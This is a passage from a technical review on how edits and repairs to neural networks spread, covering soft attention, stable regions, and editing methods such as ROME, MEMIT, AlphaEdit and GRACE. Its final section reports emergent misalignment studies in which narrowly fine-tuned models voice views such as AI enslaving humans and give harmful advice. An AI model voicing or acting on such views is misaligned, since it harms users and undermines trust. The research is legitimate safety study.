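Su and Liu also measure how far ordinary softmax attention is from the hard version. The key with the highest score is the same at every temperature, because softmax preserves the order of the scores. If the winning score is ahead of every other score by at least δ, the output differs from the winning value by at most

D (N − 1) e^(−δ/τ)

where D is the largest distance from the winning value to any other value.

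This bound shrinks quickly as the lead grows, but it is useful only when the lead is large. For 512 tokens and τ = 1, a lead of 5 gives a bound of 3.4D, which is uninformative because an average of the values is never more than D from the winning value. A lead of 10 gives 0.02D. A head that divides its attention among several tokens has no such lead, so the hard version can approximate its output poorly. Su and Liu state that softmax attention is generally not affine on any open set, so their counts are exact only for the hard version.

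This difference affects how far a fix spreads. In the earlier example with keys 1 and −1, if a fix raises the value attached to key 1 by one unit, the output rises by exactly the weight on that key.

| Query | Rise with hard attention | Rise at τ = 0.1 | Rise at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.05 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.95 |

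With hard attention, the fix applies fully in one cell and not at all in the other, as the argument from regions would predict. At τ = 1, the fix has more than a quarter of its full effect on the query −0.5, although a different key wins there. The winning key still changes at 0, but the effect of the fix changes smoothly there. The attention weight predicts the spread exactly, whereas the winning key predicts it only roughly.

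### Gates between 0 and 1

A ReLU multiplies its weighted sum x by a gate that is either 0 or 1. GELU, a smooth activation, multiplies x by P(x), the probability that a standard normal random number is less than x, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. Its output is therefore the average output of a unit that passes x through when x exceeds a standard normal random number and outputs 0 otherwise.

Swish has a gate too, and we can derive it from softmax. A ReLU chooses the larger of its two pieces, 0 and x. If we instead average the two pieces, using their own values as the scores in a softmax, we get

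(0 × e⁰ + x × e^x) / (e⁰ + e^x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

which is swish. With a temperature in the softmax, the function approaches ReLU as the temperature falls, just as soft attention approaches hard attention.

To see how a soft gate affects a fix, we can replace the ReLUs in the three-unit network f with GELUs and again set the second unit's outgoing weight to zero, which removes the term GELU(x − 1).

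| Input | Second unit's gate | Change in output with ReLU | Change in output with GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.02 | 0 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0 | +0.15 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.69 | −0.50 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 0.98 | −2.00 | −1.95 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −9.00 | −9.00 |

Unlike the ReLU version, the GELU version also affects inputs below 1, where it moves the output slightly in the opposite direction. GELU never falls below −0.17, so removing a term with an outgoing weight of 1 can raise the output by at most 0.17. Far below 1, the effect practically disappears.

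With soft gates, the rule that a fix doesn't spread through inactive units can still hold approximately. The tangent kernel also exists for smooth networks, with gradual slopes in place of on-off states, so forecasts based on it don't need region borders.

A network would have approximate linear regions if nearly all its gates were close to 0 or 1. A GELU gate is within about 0.001 of 0 or 1 only when the unit's weighted sum is above 3 or below −3. If the weighted sums in a layer followed a standard normal distribution, only 0.3% of the units would be that far from zero on a given input, and the other units' gates would vary as the input changed. A trained layer may have larger sums and therefore sharper gates, so how closely a real model resembles a ReLU network has to be measured.

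### A matrix that is right for one input

People sometimes call a language model "locally linear" to mean that one affine map of the input vectors exactly reproduces its output for a given prompt. To get this map, we run the model on the prompt, record every gate, attention weight and normalization factor, and then hold them all constant. The remaining operations are only weighted sums, so the whole model reduces to an affine map. This sense of "locally linear" has nothing to do with regions.

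The frozen map, which fixes each gate at its value for one prompt, doesn't have to be right for any other prompt, however similar. Take a single GELU unit with a weighted sum of 1.5. Its gate is 0.933, so the frozen map multiplies by 0.933 and gives the correct output of 1.400. If the sum rises to 1.6, the unit outputs 1.512, but the frozen map gives 1.493 because it ignores the change in the gate. The tangent line at 1.5 gives 1.513, which is much closer. In a ReLU network, the two maps are the same inside a region because the gates there are constant.

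An exact matrix for each input is unsurprising, because for any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix y xᵀ / ‖x‖² maps x to y. The frozen map is more informative because it comes from the model's own weights and shows how they combined to produce the output. But it doesn't define a set of inputs over which a fix must have the same effect. To predict how far a fix spreads, we need a map that stays accurate as the input changes.

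### Stable regions

Real language models might still have stable regions, sets of internal activations within which small changes barely alter the output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) looked for them in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. Black and colleagues expected neighboring polytopes to apply similar maps, and a stable region could be a large group of such polytopes.

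Janiak and colleagues started with two prompts and recorded the residual stream of each after the first layer, at the last token. Call these activations A and B. They then ran the model on the first prompt but replaced A with

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. At each step, they measured how far the residual stream after the last layer had moved from its original value, and divided this by the distance at α = 1. If A and B are in different stable regions, the curve should be flat at first, jump at the border, and then be flat again.

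They found this shape for three pairs of dissimilar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". The curve was close to a straight line for three pairs of similar prompts, including a pair that differed only in whether the last word was "mist" or "dust".

To test this more widely, Janiak and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books and used OLMo and Qwen2 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The typical jump was steeper in larger models. In OLMo models, the curves were almost straight before training and became steeper during it. The steepening leveled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. Two-dimensional slices through the larger model's activations showed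 a smooth gradient before training and distinct patches with sharp borders afterwards. The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

The evidence that these regions correspond to meaning is weaker. In a larger sample of pairs, those with the gentlest curves consistently ended in the same token, and those with the steepest curves ended in different ones. But many of the pairs with gentle curves had little else in common, such as a Bible verse beginning "And when the" and a passage ending "how much I am in the". After only one layer, the activation at the last position probably still depends mostly on the last token, so the regions may separate tokens at least as much as meanings. Replacing activations after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B still produced a jump, though a smoother one, and repeating the comparison of meanings there would be useful.

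The straight curves for similar prompts are also ambiguous. Janiak and colleagues interpret them as a sign that both activations are in the same stable region. But they divide by the total distance, so every curve ends at 1. A straight line could mean that the output hardly moved, or that it moved a long way at a steady rate, and only the first would indicate a stable region.

### Are stable regions larger than polytopes?

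Janiak and colleagues think that stable regions are much larger than polytopes. They counted the gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B whose sign differed between the two ends of the path, and usually found hundreds or thousands, although the output seemed to jump only once. They call this direct evidence in an appendix, but in the main discussion they describe their evidence about size as only indirect.

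This evidence is better described as indirect. Qwen2's gates are smooth, so a sign change doesn't mark the border of an exact linear region. More importantly, the count covers the whole path, including the jump. To show that one stable region contains many polytopes, we would have to find many sign changes on a flat part of the curve. The last layer's output barely changes there, so its gates may barely change either, and most of the sign changes could happen at the jump.

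We could settle this by counting the sign changes in every layer between each pair of neighboring steps. If hundreds occurred while the output stayed almost constant, borders between polytopes would predict changes in the output poorly. If nearly all the sign changes occurred at the jump, a high density of borders would mark the edge of a stable region.

The experiment also changes activations, whereas a fix changes weights, though editing an early layer's weights does move the activations it produces. If an activation is deep inside a stable region, a small edit should have little effect on the output. If it is near the edge, the output could change a lot, even if the input doesn't resemble the repaired one. The distance to the edge, in the direction the edit moves the activation, might therefore predict how far a fix spreads. Janiak and colleagues didn't test this, since they didn't edit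 the models.

### Repairing networks with smooth activations

Tao and colleagues repaired networks with smooth activations, but these were small digit classifiers, not transformers. They ran their foggy-digit test with APRNN on two more networks, each the size of their smallest ReLU classifier. One used GELU and the other used Hardswish, which is 0 below −3, x above 3, and x(x + 3)/6 in between. Each cell gives drawdown, then generalization, in percentage points.

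| Digits repaired | Hardswish | GELU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 / 5.54 | 0.05 / 1.38 |
| 10 | 9.15 / 13.08 | 13.24 / 6.49 |
| 50 | 25.61 / 17.53 | 32.60 / 8.66 |
| 100 | 25.28 / 25.44 | 42.21 / 13.80 |

After 100 repairs, the ReLU network lost only 1.3 points on clean digits. The GELU network lost more than 30 times as much and gained less than half as much on foggy digits. These results alone may not show that fixes spread more harmfully in smooth networks.

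APRNN, however, needs every unit to be on a straight piece of its activation function for each repaired input. In a ReLU network, every unit already is, so the original weights satisfy this requirement. Hardswish is straight only below −3 and above 3. If a unit's weighted sum is 0.1, APRNN has to raise it to at least 3, which increases the unit's output from 0.05 to at least 3. If the sum is −0.1, APRNN has to lower it to −3 or less.

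These repairs changed the second hidden layer, which has 100 units. Repairing 100 digits imposes 10,000 such conditions, and the layer has only 10,100 weights and biases. Much of the change to the network may have come from pushing units out of the curved part of Hardswish, with only a small part needed to correct the digits. This would also explain why drawdown was low for one digit and much higher for 50, though repairing more digits tends to be harder with any method.

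GELU has no exactly linear piece, so APRNN's guarantee can't apply to it without some approximation. Tao and colleagues' algorithm gives the conditions for ReLU and Hardswish but not for GELU, though they confirmed that the repaired GELU network classified all the chosen digits correctly. They describe keeping drawdown low in such networks as an open challenge.

The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of the activation function and the method. One test would be to repair a ReLU network with APRNN while requiring every weighted sum to be above 3 or below −3. If drawdown rose to about 25 points, the method's conditions would be enough to explain the Hardswish result. Another test would be to repair the same GELU network by fine-tuning, or with PRDNN, which in theory doesn't need straight pieces to repair single inputs. If drawdown stayed near 42 points with those methods, the smooth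 activation would be a more likely cause.

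## What predicts the side effects of edits to language models

Transformers have no exact linear regions, but researchers have made thousands of small edits to language models and measured what else changed. Most of these edits replace one fact with another. We can use the results to compare several predictors of spread on real models, although none of the predictors is based on regions.

### Testing an edit

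A fact such as "the Space Needle is in Seattle" links a subject to an object through a relation. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts for testing edits. An edit might move the Space Needle to Paris. They use false facts because a model is unlikely to believe them already. Each test compares the probabilities of the new object and the old one:

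- On the edited prompt and two paraphrases of it, the new object should be more likely.
- On ten "neighborhood" prompts about other subjects that share the old object, such as other places in Seattle, the old object should stay more likely.

A model with no preference between the two objects would score about 50%.

The damage from a single edit is mostly close to the edited fact, so testing unrelated facts reveals much less. Meng and colleagues tried seven editing methods on zsRE, a question-answering dataset, and checked a randomly chosen fact after each edit. Accuracy was between 23.2% and 24.9% for all seven, compared with 24.2% before editing. Yet fine-tuning, one of the seven, cut the neighborhood score on CounterFact from 78% to 40%.

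An edit should sometimes change a model's answers to prompts that look nothing like the edited one. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, the model should also change its answer about which language he speaks. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) named such consequences ripple effects and introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for them. Four of its six tests check answers that should change: logical consequences, two kinds of question that combine the edited fact with another, and questions that call the subject by another name. The other two check facts that should stay the same. Editing methods usually get the edited fact right more than 90% of the time, but rarely exceed 50% on even the easiest ripple test. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the weights.

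All of these tests can miss damage that nobody thought to look for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared free-form answers before and after edits whose targets included Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model brought up Albanian and Soviet politics on unrelated prompts and was more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard personality test that uses only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" showed almost no change. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) recommends measuring changes in the model's behavior on a continuous scale, because pass-or-fail tests poorly detect differences in how well editing methods protect other facts. *RippleBench* (2025) sorts test questions by how close their topics are to the edited one, to show how damage varies with distance.

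### Which activations a ROME edit reaches

Meng and colleagues also developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). To decide where to edit, they added noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored its activations one at a time. Restoring the middle feed-forward layers at the subject's last token did the most to recover the right answer.

ROME changes the second weight matrix W of one of these layers. The matrix receives the outputs of the layer's hidden units, a list of numbers that researchers call a key, and turns it into another list called a value. ROME makes an edit in three steps:

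1. Find the subject's key, k*, by averaging over 50 short random texts that end with the subject.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v* that makes the model give the new object.
3. Change W so that k* produces v* exactly, with as little effect as possible on keys sampled from Wikipedia.

The result is a rank-one edit, so its effect on any other text depends on how well that text's key matches one direction. For ROME the direction is C⁻¹k*, where C is the average of kkᵀ over the sampled keys. At a key k, the layer's output therefore moves by

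(v* − Wk*) × (k* · C⁻¹k) / (k* · C⁻¹k*)

The fraction is 1 at the edited subject. At any other key it gives the share of the correction that leaks there.

Suppose the layer has only two units and the first is usually more active, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let k* = (1, 1). The keys (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same plain inner product with k*, so a gradient descent step on W would affect both equally. ROME applies 0.4 times the correction to the first and 1.6 times to the second. Its edits rely less on directions that are common in ordinary text and more on rarer ones.

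This is the overlap of active units again, with commonly used directions counting for less. Region borders don't appear in the formula.

The formula also shows why other facts about the same subject are at risk. In a left-to-right model, the activations at "Curie" don't depend on the words that follow. "Pierre Curie worked in" and "Pierre Curie was born in" therefore produce the same key at that token, and ROME adds the same vector to both. Only later computation can make the change affect one prompt and not the other. ROME tries to limit this side effect by choosing a v* that barely changes the model's predictions after "Pierre Curie is a".

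On facts about other subjects, ROME worked well. These are the percentages of CounterFact tests passed after single edits to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

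Limiting the weight changes protected neighboring facts, but the edit then often failed on paraphrases. ROME did well on both, which suggests that the direction of an edit matters at least as much as its size.

### Many edits with MEMIT

ROME's edits interfere with each other when they accumulate. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, computes many edits together. It puts the new keys into the columns of a matrix K₁ and the corrections they need into the columns of R, then changes W by

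Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is C multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, which sets how strongly to protect old facts against new ones.

For a single edit with key k₁, let q = k₁ · C₀⁻¹k₁. Under the formula, MEMIT applies a fraction q/(1 + q) of the correction at k₁, and the change at any other key, relative to the change at k₁, is the same as with ROME. So in one layer, MEMIT makes a slightly weaker edit that spreads in the same pattern. With thousands of edits, the side effects of all of them add up at every other key.

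MEMIT also spreads the correction across several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, it edits six. The first supplies a sixth of the correction, the second supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on.

ROME worked well for up to 10 successive edits to GPT-J but got worse from 32 onward. After 10,000, it scored about 50% on the edited prompts, the paraphrases and the neighborhood prompts, no better than chance. MEMIT scored 98.9% on the edited prompts after 10,000 edits, but it is much less reliable when the edits arrive one after another, as they would in practice. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit GPT-J one fact at a time and found that the neighborhood score kept falling. The model also forgot some earlier edits, but only about a third as many as with ROME.

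### Restricting edits to unused directions

MEMIT penalizes changes along commonly used directions, while *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes them. It collects the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts into a matrix K₀ and finds the null space, the set of directions perpendicular to all of those keys. It then multiplies the edit Δ by a matrix P that keeps only the part in the null space. Since ΔPK₀ = 0, the edited layer gives exactly the same output as before on those keys, however large the edit is.

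Suppose a layer has three units and the protected keys use only the first two. If the edited fact has the key (3, 0, 1), AlphaEdit can act only on the third number. A protected key such as (5, 2, 0) gets none of the correction, but the key (0, 1, 2), which is outside the sample, gets twice as much as the edited fact.

In a real model, hardly any direction is completely unused, so AlphaEdit counts a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in the matrix K₀K₀ᵀ is below 0.01. The guarantee is therefore approximate and covers only the sampled keys. The table gives neighborhood scores on CounterFact, in percent.

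| Model and edits | No edit | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 10,000 edits, MEMIT in one batch | 83.5 | 50.2 | 73.7 | – |
| GPT-J, 2,000 successive edits | 83.1 | 52.1 | 63.6 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3 (8B), 2,000 successive edits | 89.5 | 49.4 | 51.6 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit did much better than MEMIT on both models. On Llama 3, it also got 98.9% of the edited prompts right, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But Llama 3's neighborhood score still fell by almost 22 points, even though the theorem rules out any change on protected facts. Many neighborhood prompts probably have keys that lie partly outside the directions covered by the Wikipedia sample.

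Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got a similar score for Llama 3, 69.0%. When they continued to 10,000 successive edits, performance was stable up to 3,000 and deteriorated after about 5,000. Long series of edits also reduced general abilities and changed which requests the model refused. One likely reason is that the null space has a fixed number of dimensions, and each new edit must avoid disturbing the earlier ones. AlphaEdit's advantage was also uneven across newer models. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, 2,000 edits lowered the neighborhood score from 85.1% to 60.0%.

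### Gradient similarity

AlphaEdit limits spread but does not predict which facts will change. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to predict this. They reasoned that facts stored in similar parameters should respond similarly to an edit. For each fact, they took the gradient of the probability of its answer with respect to the model's parameters. They defined GradSim as the cosine between the gradients of two facts. This equals the tangent kernel divided by the lengths of the two gradients, so it depends only on their relative direction.

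They applied ROME and MEMIT to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 (7B), using edits from RippleEdits, and compared GradSim with three measures of success on the related questions:

- the share of 50 sampled answers that contained the correct new answer;
- the rise in the log-probability of that answer;
- the same rise divided by the rise for the edited fact.

GradSim was positively correlated with success across models, methods and measures, with Pearson correlations as high as 0.85. However, the points fell into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A correlation across two clusters can be high even if GradSim predicts little of the variation within each cluster.

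They also studied three kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring "not" | After the edit, the model completes "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria" | Very high between the original and negated facts |
| Repeating the new answer | The model answers "Syria" when asked which language he speaks | Much higher for "Syria" than for the correct answer, "Arabic" |
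| Changing language | An edit made in one language doesn't carry over to another | Close to zero |

The paper's abstract attributes all three failures to low similarity, but the paper's own measurements show high similarity for negation. That high value correctly predicts spread, because the negated sentence changes along with the original one, even though it shouldn't change in that way. Like the tangent kernel, GradSim doesn't distinguish wanted spread from unwanted spread.

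Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in log-probability on the two RippleEdits tests of unwanted spread, where answers should stay the same. They take this as a sign that GradSim is specific to ripple effects, but it is a serious limitation for an engineer who wants to know what an edit will break.

### Similar activations

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, compared gradient similarity with a simpler measure, CLaRE, on the same edits. CLaRE is the cosine similarity between the residual streams of two facts, each taken at the last token of the fact's subject. They measured it at the last layer that earlier work had linked to factual recall, about a third of the way through the model.

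They applied five editing methods to three models, using 1,000 pairs of facts. Each pair has one fact to edit and one that should not change. The table shows rank correlations between each predictor and the overall change in the model's next-token scores on the fact that should not change. Each range covers the five methods.

| Model | Gradient similarity | Activation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54–0.56 | 0.85–0.92 |
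| GPT-J | 0.63–0.69 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.39–0.47 | 0.80–0.88 |

Elsewhere the paper reports correlations of only 0.62 to 0.71 for activation similarity on Llama 3, in what appears to be the same comparison. These are still well above the correlations for gradients. All the correlations may be higher than they would be for randomly chosen facts, because Baser and colleagues selected pairs to cover a wide range of changes. This selection affects both predictors, though perhaps not equally.

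Unlike Qin and colleagues, they found that gradient similarity predicts changes to facts that should stay the same, though only moderately. One possible reason for the difference is that they ignored the direction of each change. If an edit raises some entangled answers and lowers others, the signed changes can cancel out in a correlation, even when their sizes correlate with similarity.

The formula for ROME suggests why activations predicted side effects better than gradients. The edit spreads according to how closely keys match, and the layer computes its keys from the residual stream. A gradient over the whole model includes millions of parameters that the edit does not change. By the same reasoning, a cosine weighted by C⁻¹ should predict side effects better still for ROME and MEMIT, but Baser and colleagues used the plain cosine.

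They also found that facts hardly changed when their cosine similarity to the edited fact was below about 0.7, and that the changes grew sharply above that level, though not for every pair. In GPT-2 XL, the facts about the capitals of Denmark and Sweden had a similarity of 0.88, but editing Denmark's capital to London changed the log-probability of Stockholm by only 0.07. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, so the facts at risk lie in a wide cone around the edited one. In GPT-J, the cone around Kate Winslet's citizenship contained 1,257 of the 11,427 facts they collected.

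Factual relationships are a worse predictor of where edits spread than similarity inside the model. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) built a network of the facts that changed together under the editing method MEMIT. As the number of edits grew, this network became more like one based on similarity inside the model and less like the original graph of factual relationships.

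### Wanted and unwanted spread on the same edits

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared three predictors and separated wanted from unwanted spread. They applied five editing methods to GPT-J, one edit at a time. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong.

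Two differences between the tests can explain why that second figure seems to conflict with ROME's small effect on CounterFact neighborhoods. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts are about other subjects, whereas Huang and colleagues' protected facts include other facts about the edited subject, such as a player's nationality after an edit to the player's team. As we saw, such facts can have exactly the same key as the edited fact. Huang and colleagues also require the model to give the right answer, which is stricter than CounterFact's requirement that it prefer the old object to the new one.

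They divided the edits into three equal groups by each predictor and compared the groups.

| Predictor, measured before the edit | Wanted spread | Unwanted spread |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of keys | Highest at medium similarity | Rises with similarity |
| Similarity of gradients | Rises for most methods | Weaker relationship |
| How tightly the protected facts' keys cluster | No comparable gain | Rises most clearly |

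The middle row matches Qin and colleagues' finding that gradient similarity mainly predicts wanted spread. A simple explanation for the first row is that one weight matrix can't easily produce different new answers for two facts whose keys are almost the same.

These are correlations, but Huang and colleagues came closer to a causal test by building an editing method that uses key similarity. The method penalizes large corrections to facts whose keys resemble protected ones. When they removed this penalty in Llama 3, two scores for protecting other facts fell by 16 and 19 points, while three scores for wanted spread fell by less than 2. Removing a different term, which keeps the new values of closely related facts similar, lowered the wanted-spread scores by about 11 points each. These results suggest that an editor can reduce side effects by taking key similarity into account.

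### No comparison with linear regions

No known study compares a region-based measure with these predictors on the same edits. Baser and colleagues compared gradients with activations, and Huang and colleagues added the density of keys. Neither group counted region borders or gates that change sign.

Such a test would be fairly easy to run on existing data. For each pair of facts, a researcher could count the hidden units in the edited layer whose gates have different signs for the two facts. Pairs that share a subject and have the same key would have a count of zero, so only pairs with different keys would be informative. If the count predicted side effects among pairs with equal cosine similarity between their keys, borders would provide information that the cosine lacks. The formula for ROME gives no reason to expect this within the edited layer, although borders in later layers might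 matter.

### GRACE and its radius

GRACE, introduced in *Aging with GRACE* (2022), doesn't change the model's weights and lets the engineer decide how far a correction applies. It attaches a list of corrections to one layer. Each correction has a key (the activation entering the layer on an edited input), a replacement value for the layer's output, and a radius. When a new activation falls within the radius of the nearest key, GRACE substitutes the stored value, and otherwise the layer runs as usual.

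Each further edit changes the list in one of three ways:

1. If the new activation is far from every key, GRACE adds an entry with a standard radius.
2. If it is close to a key with the same correct answer, GRACE enlarges that entry's radius.
3. If it is close to a key with a different answer, GRACE splits the area between the old entry and a new one.

The radius limits where an edit applies, as the linear region does in a region-confined patch, but the engineer sets the radius, while the network's weights determine the region. In the three-unit network, an entry at 1.5 with a radius of 0.3 would change the output for inputs from 1.2 to 1.8, only part of the linear region from 1 to 2. A radius of 1 would cover the whole region and parts of both neighbors. A ball also has the same width in every direction, so an engineer can make it cover several similar inputs that the thin regions of an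 image classifier would separate.

GRACE's correction is cruder than a region patch because it uses the same value throughout the ball and the output can jump at its edge.

GRACE's edits have a precise boundary, but unrelated inputs can still fall inside it. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) measured how well seven methods preserved unrelated knowledge, and GRACE came last on Llama 2 (7B), behind ROME and MEMIT. Since GRACE changes nothing outside its balls, unrelated questions must have produced activations inside them. This could easily happen if the layer's activations depend more on a question's wording than on its subject. *Aging with GRACE* acknowledges that choosing which token's activation to compare is more delicate in models that generate text. As with ROME, an edit's spread depends on distances between activations, so an engineer choosing a radius still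 has to know which activations should receive the same edit.

### Emergent misalignment

All these methods try to keep an edit narrow, but the effects of ordinary fine-tuning can spread much further. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without warning the user. When asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, the model then gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original model gave none. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. It almost disappeared when the training examples contained similar code but the user had asked for it for a security class.

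Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 (70B) on risky financial advice, and the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that such rates can change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

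The insecure-code result is hard to explain by how similar the inputs are. A request for a Python function and a question about the future of AI have little in common, and the security-class examples produced almost no spread even though their code was similar.

The change to the weights can nevertheless be very simple. A rank-one adapter, which adds a single matrix uvᵀ to a layer, is enough to cause emergent misalignment. For every prompt x, the adapter adds a multiple of the same direction u, and v · h(x) sets that multiple. Broad spread therefore requires only that v · h(x) is large for general questions as well as coding prompts, and that u has a general effect through the later layers, such as making the model give harmful advice.

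Several experiments support the idea of shared internal directions or components:

- *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) identified weights associated with misalignment in one domain and removed them before fine-tuning the model on another. This often reduced the emergent misalignment that followed. The paper also cites earlier work that traced the effect to "persona features", directions in activation space that represent a type of character.
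- *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) estimated a misalignment direction in several fine-tuned models and traced it to particular attention heads. Three locations were common to the models, and activations from one model could partly replace those of another there.
- In the financial-advice experiment, adding a direction for honesty, taken from the original model, lowered the misaligned rate from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. The old direction still worked after fine-tuning, but it removed only about half of the problem.

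*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to forecasting these side effects. A model's activations on the evaluation questions, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, predicted how aligned its answers to each question would be afterwards. Similarly, Baser and colleagues found that activations measured before a factual edit indicated what would change. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found that fine-tuning shifted the activations on training prompts and evaluation questions along partly the same directions. The more these directions overlapped, the more alike the shifts tended to be.

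Shared directions explain how the effects of narrow training can spread, but not why training produces a general direction when a narrow one would also fit the examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes this question as still open in November 2026. The security-class control suggests that the answer depends on what the examples imply about the assistant. The distance between two prompts and the number of region borders between them don't measure this.
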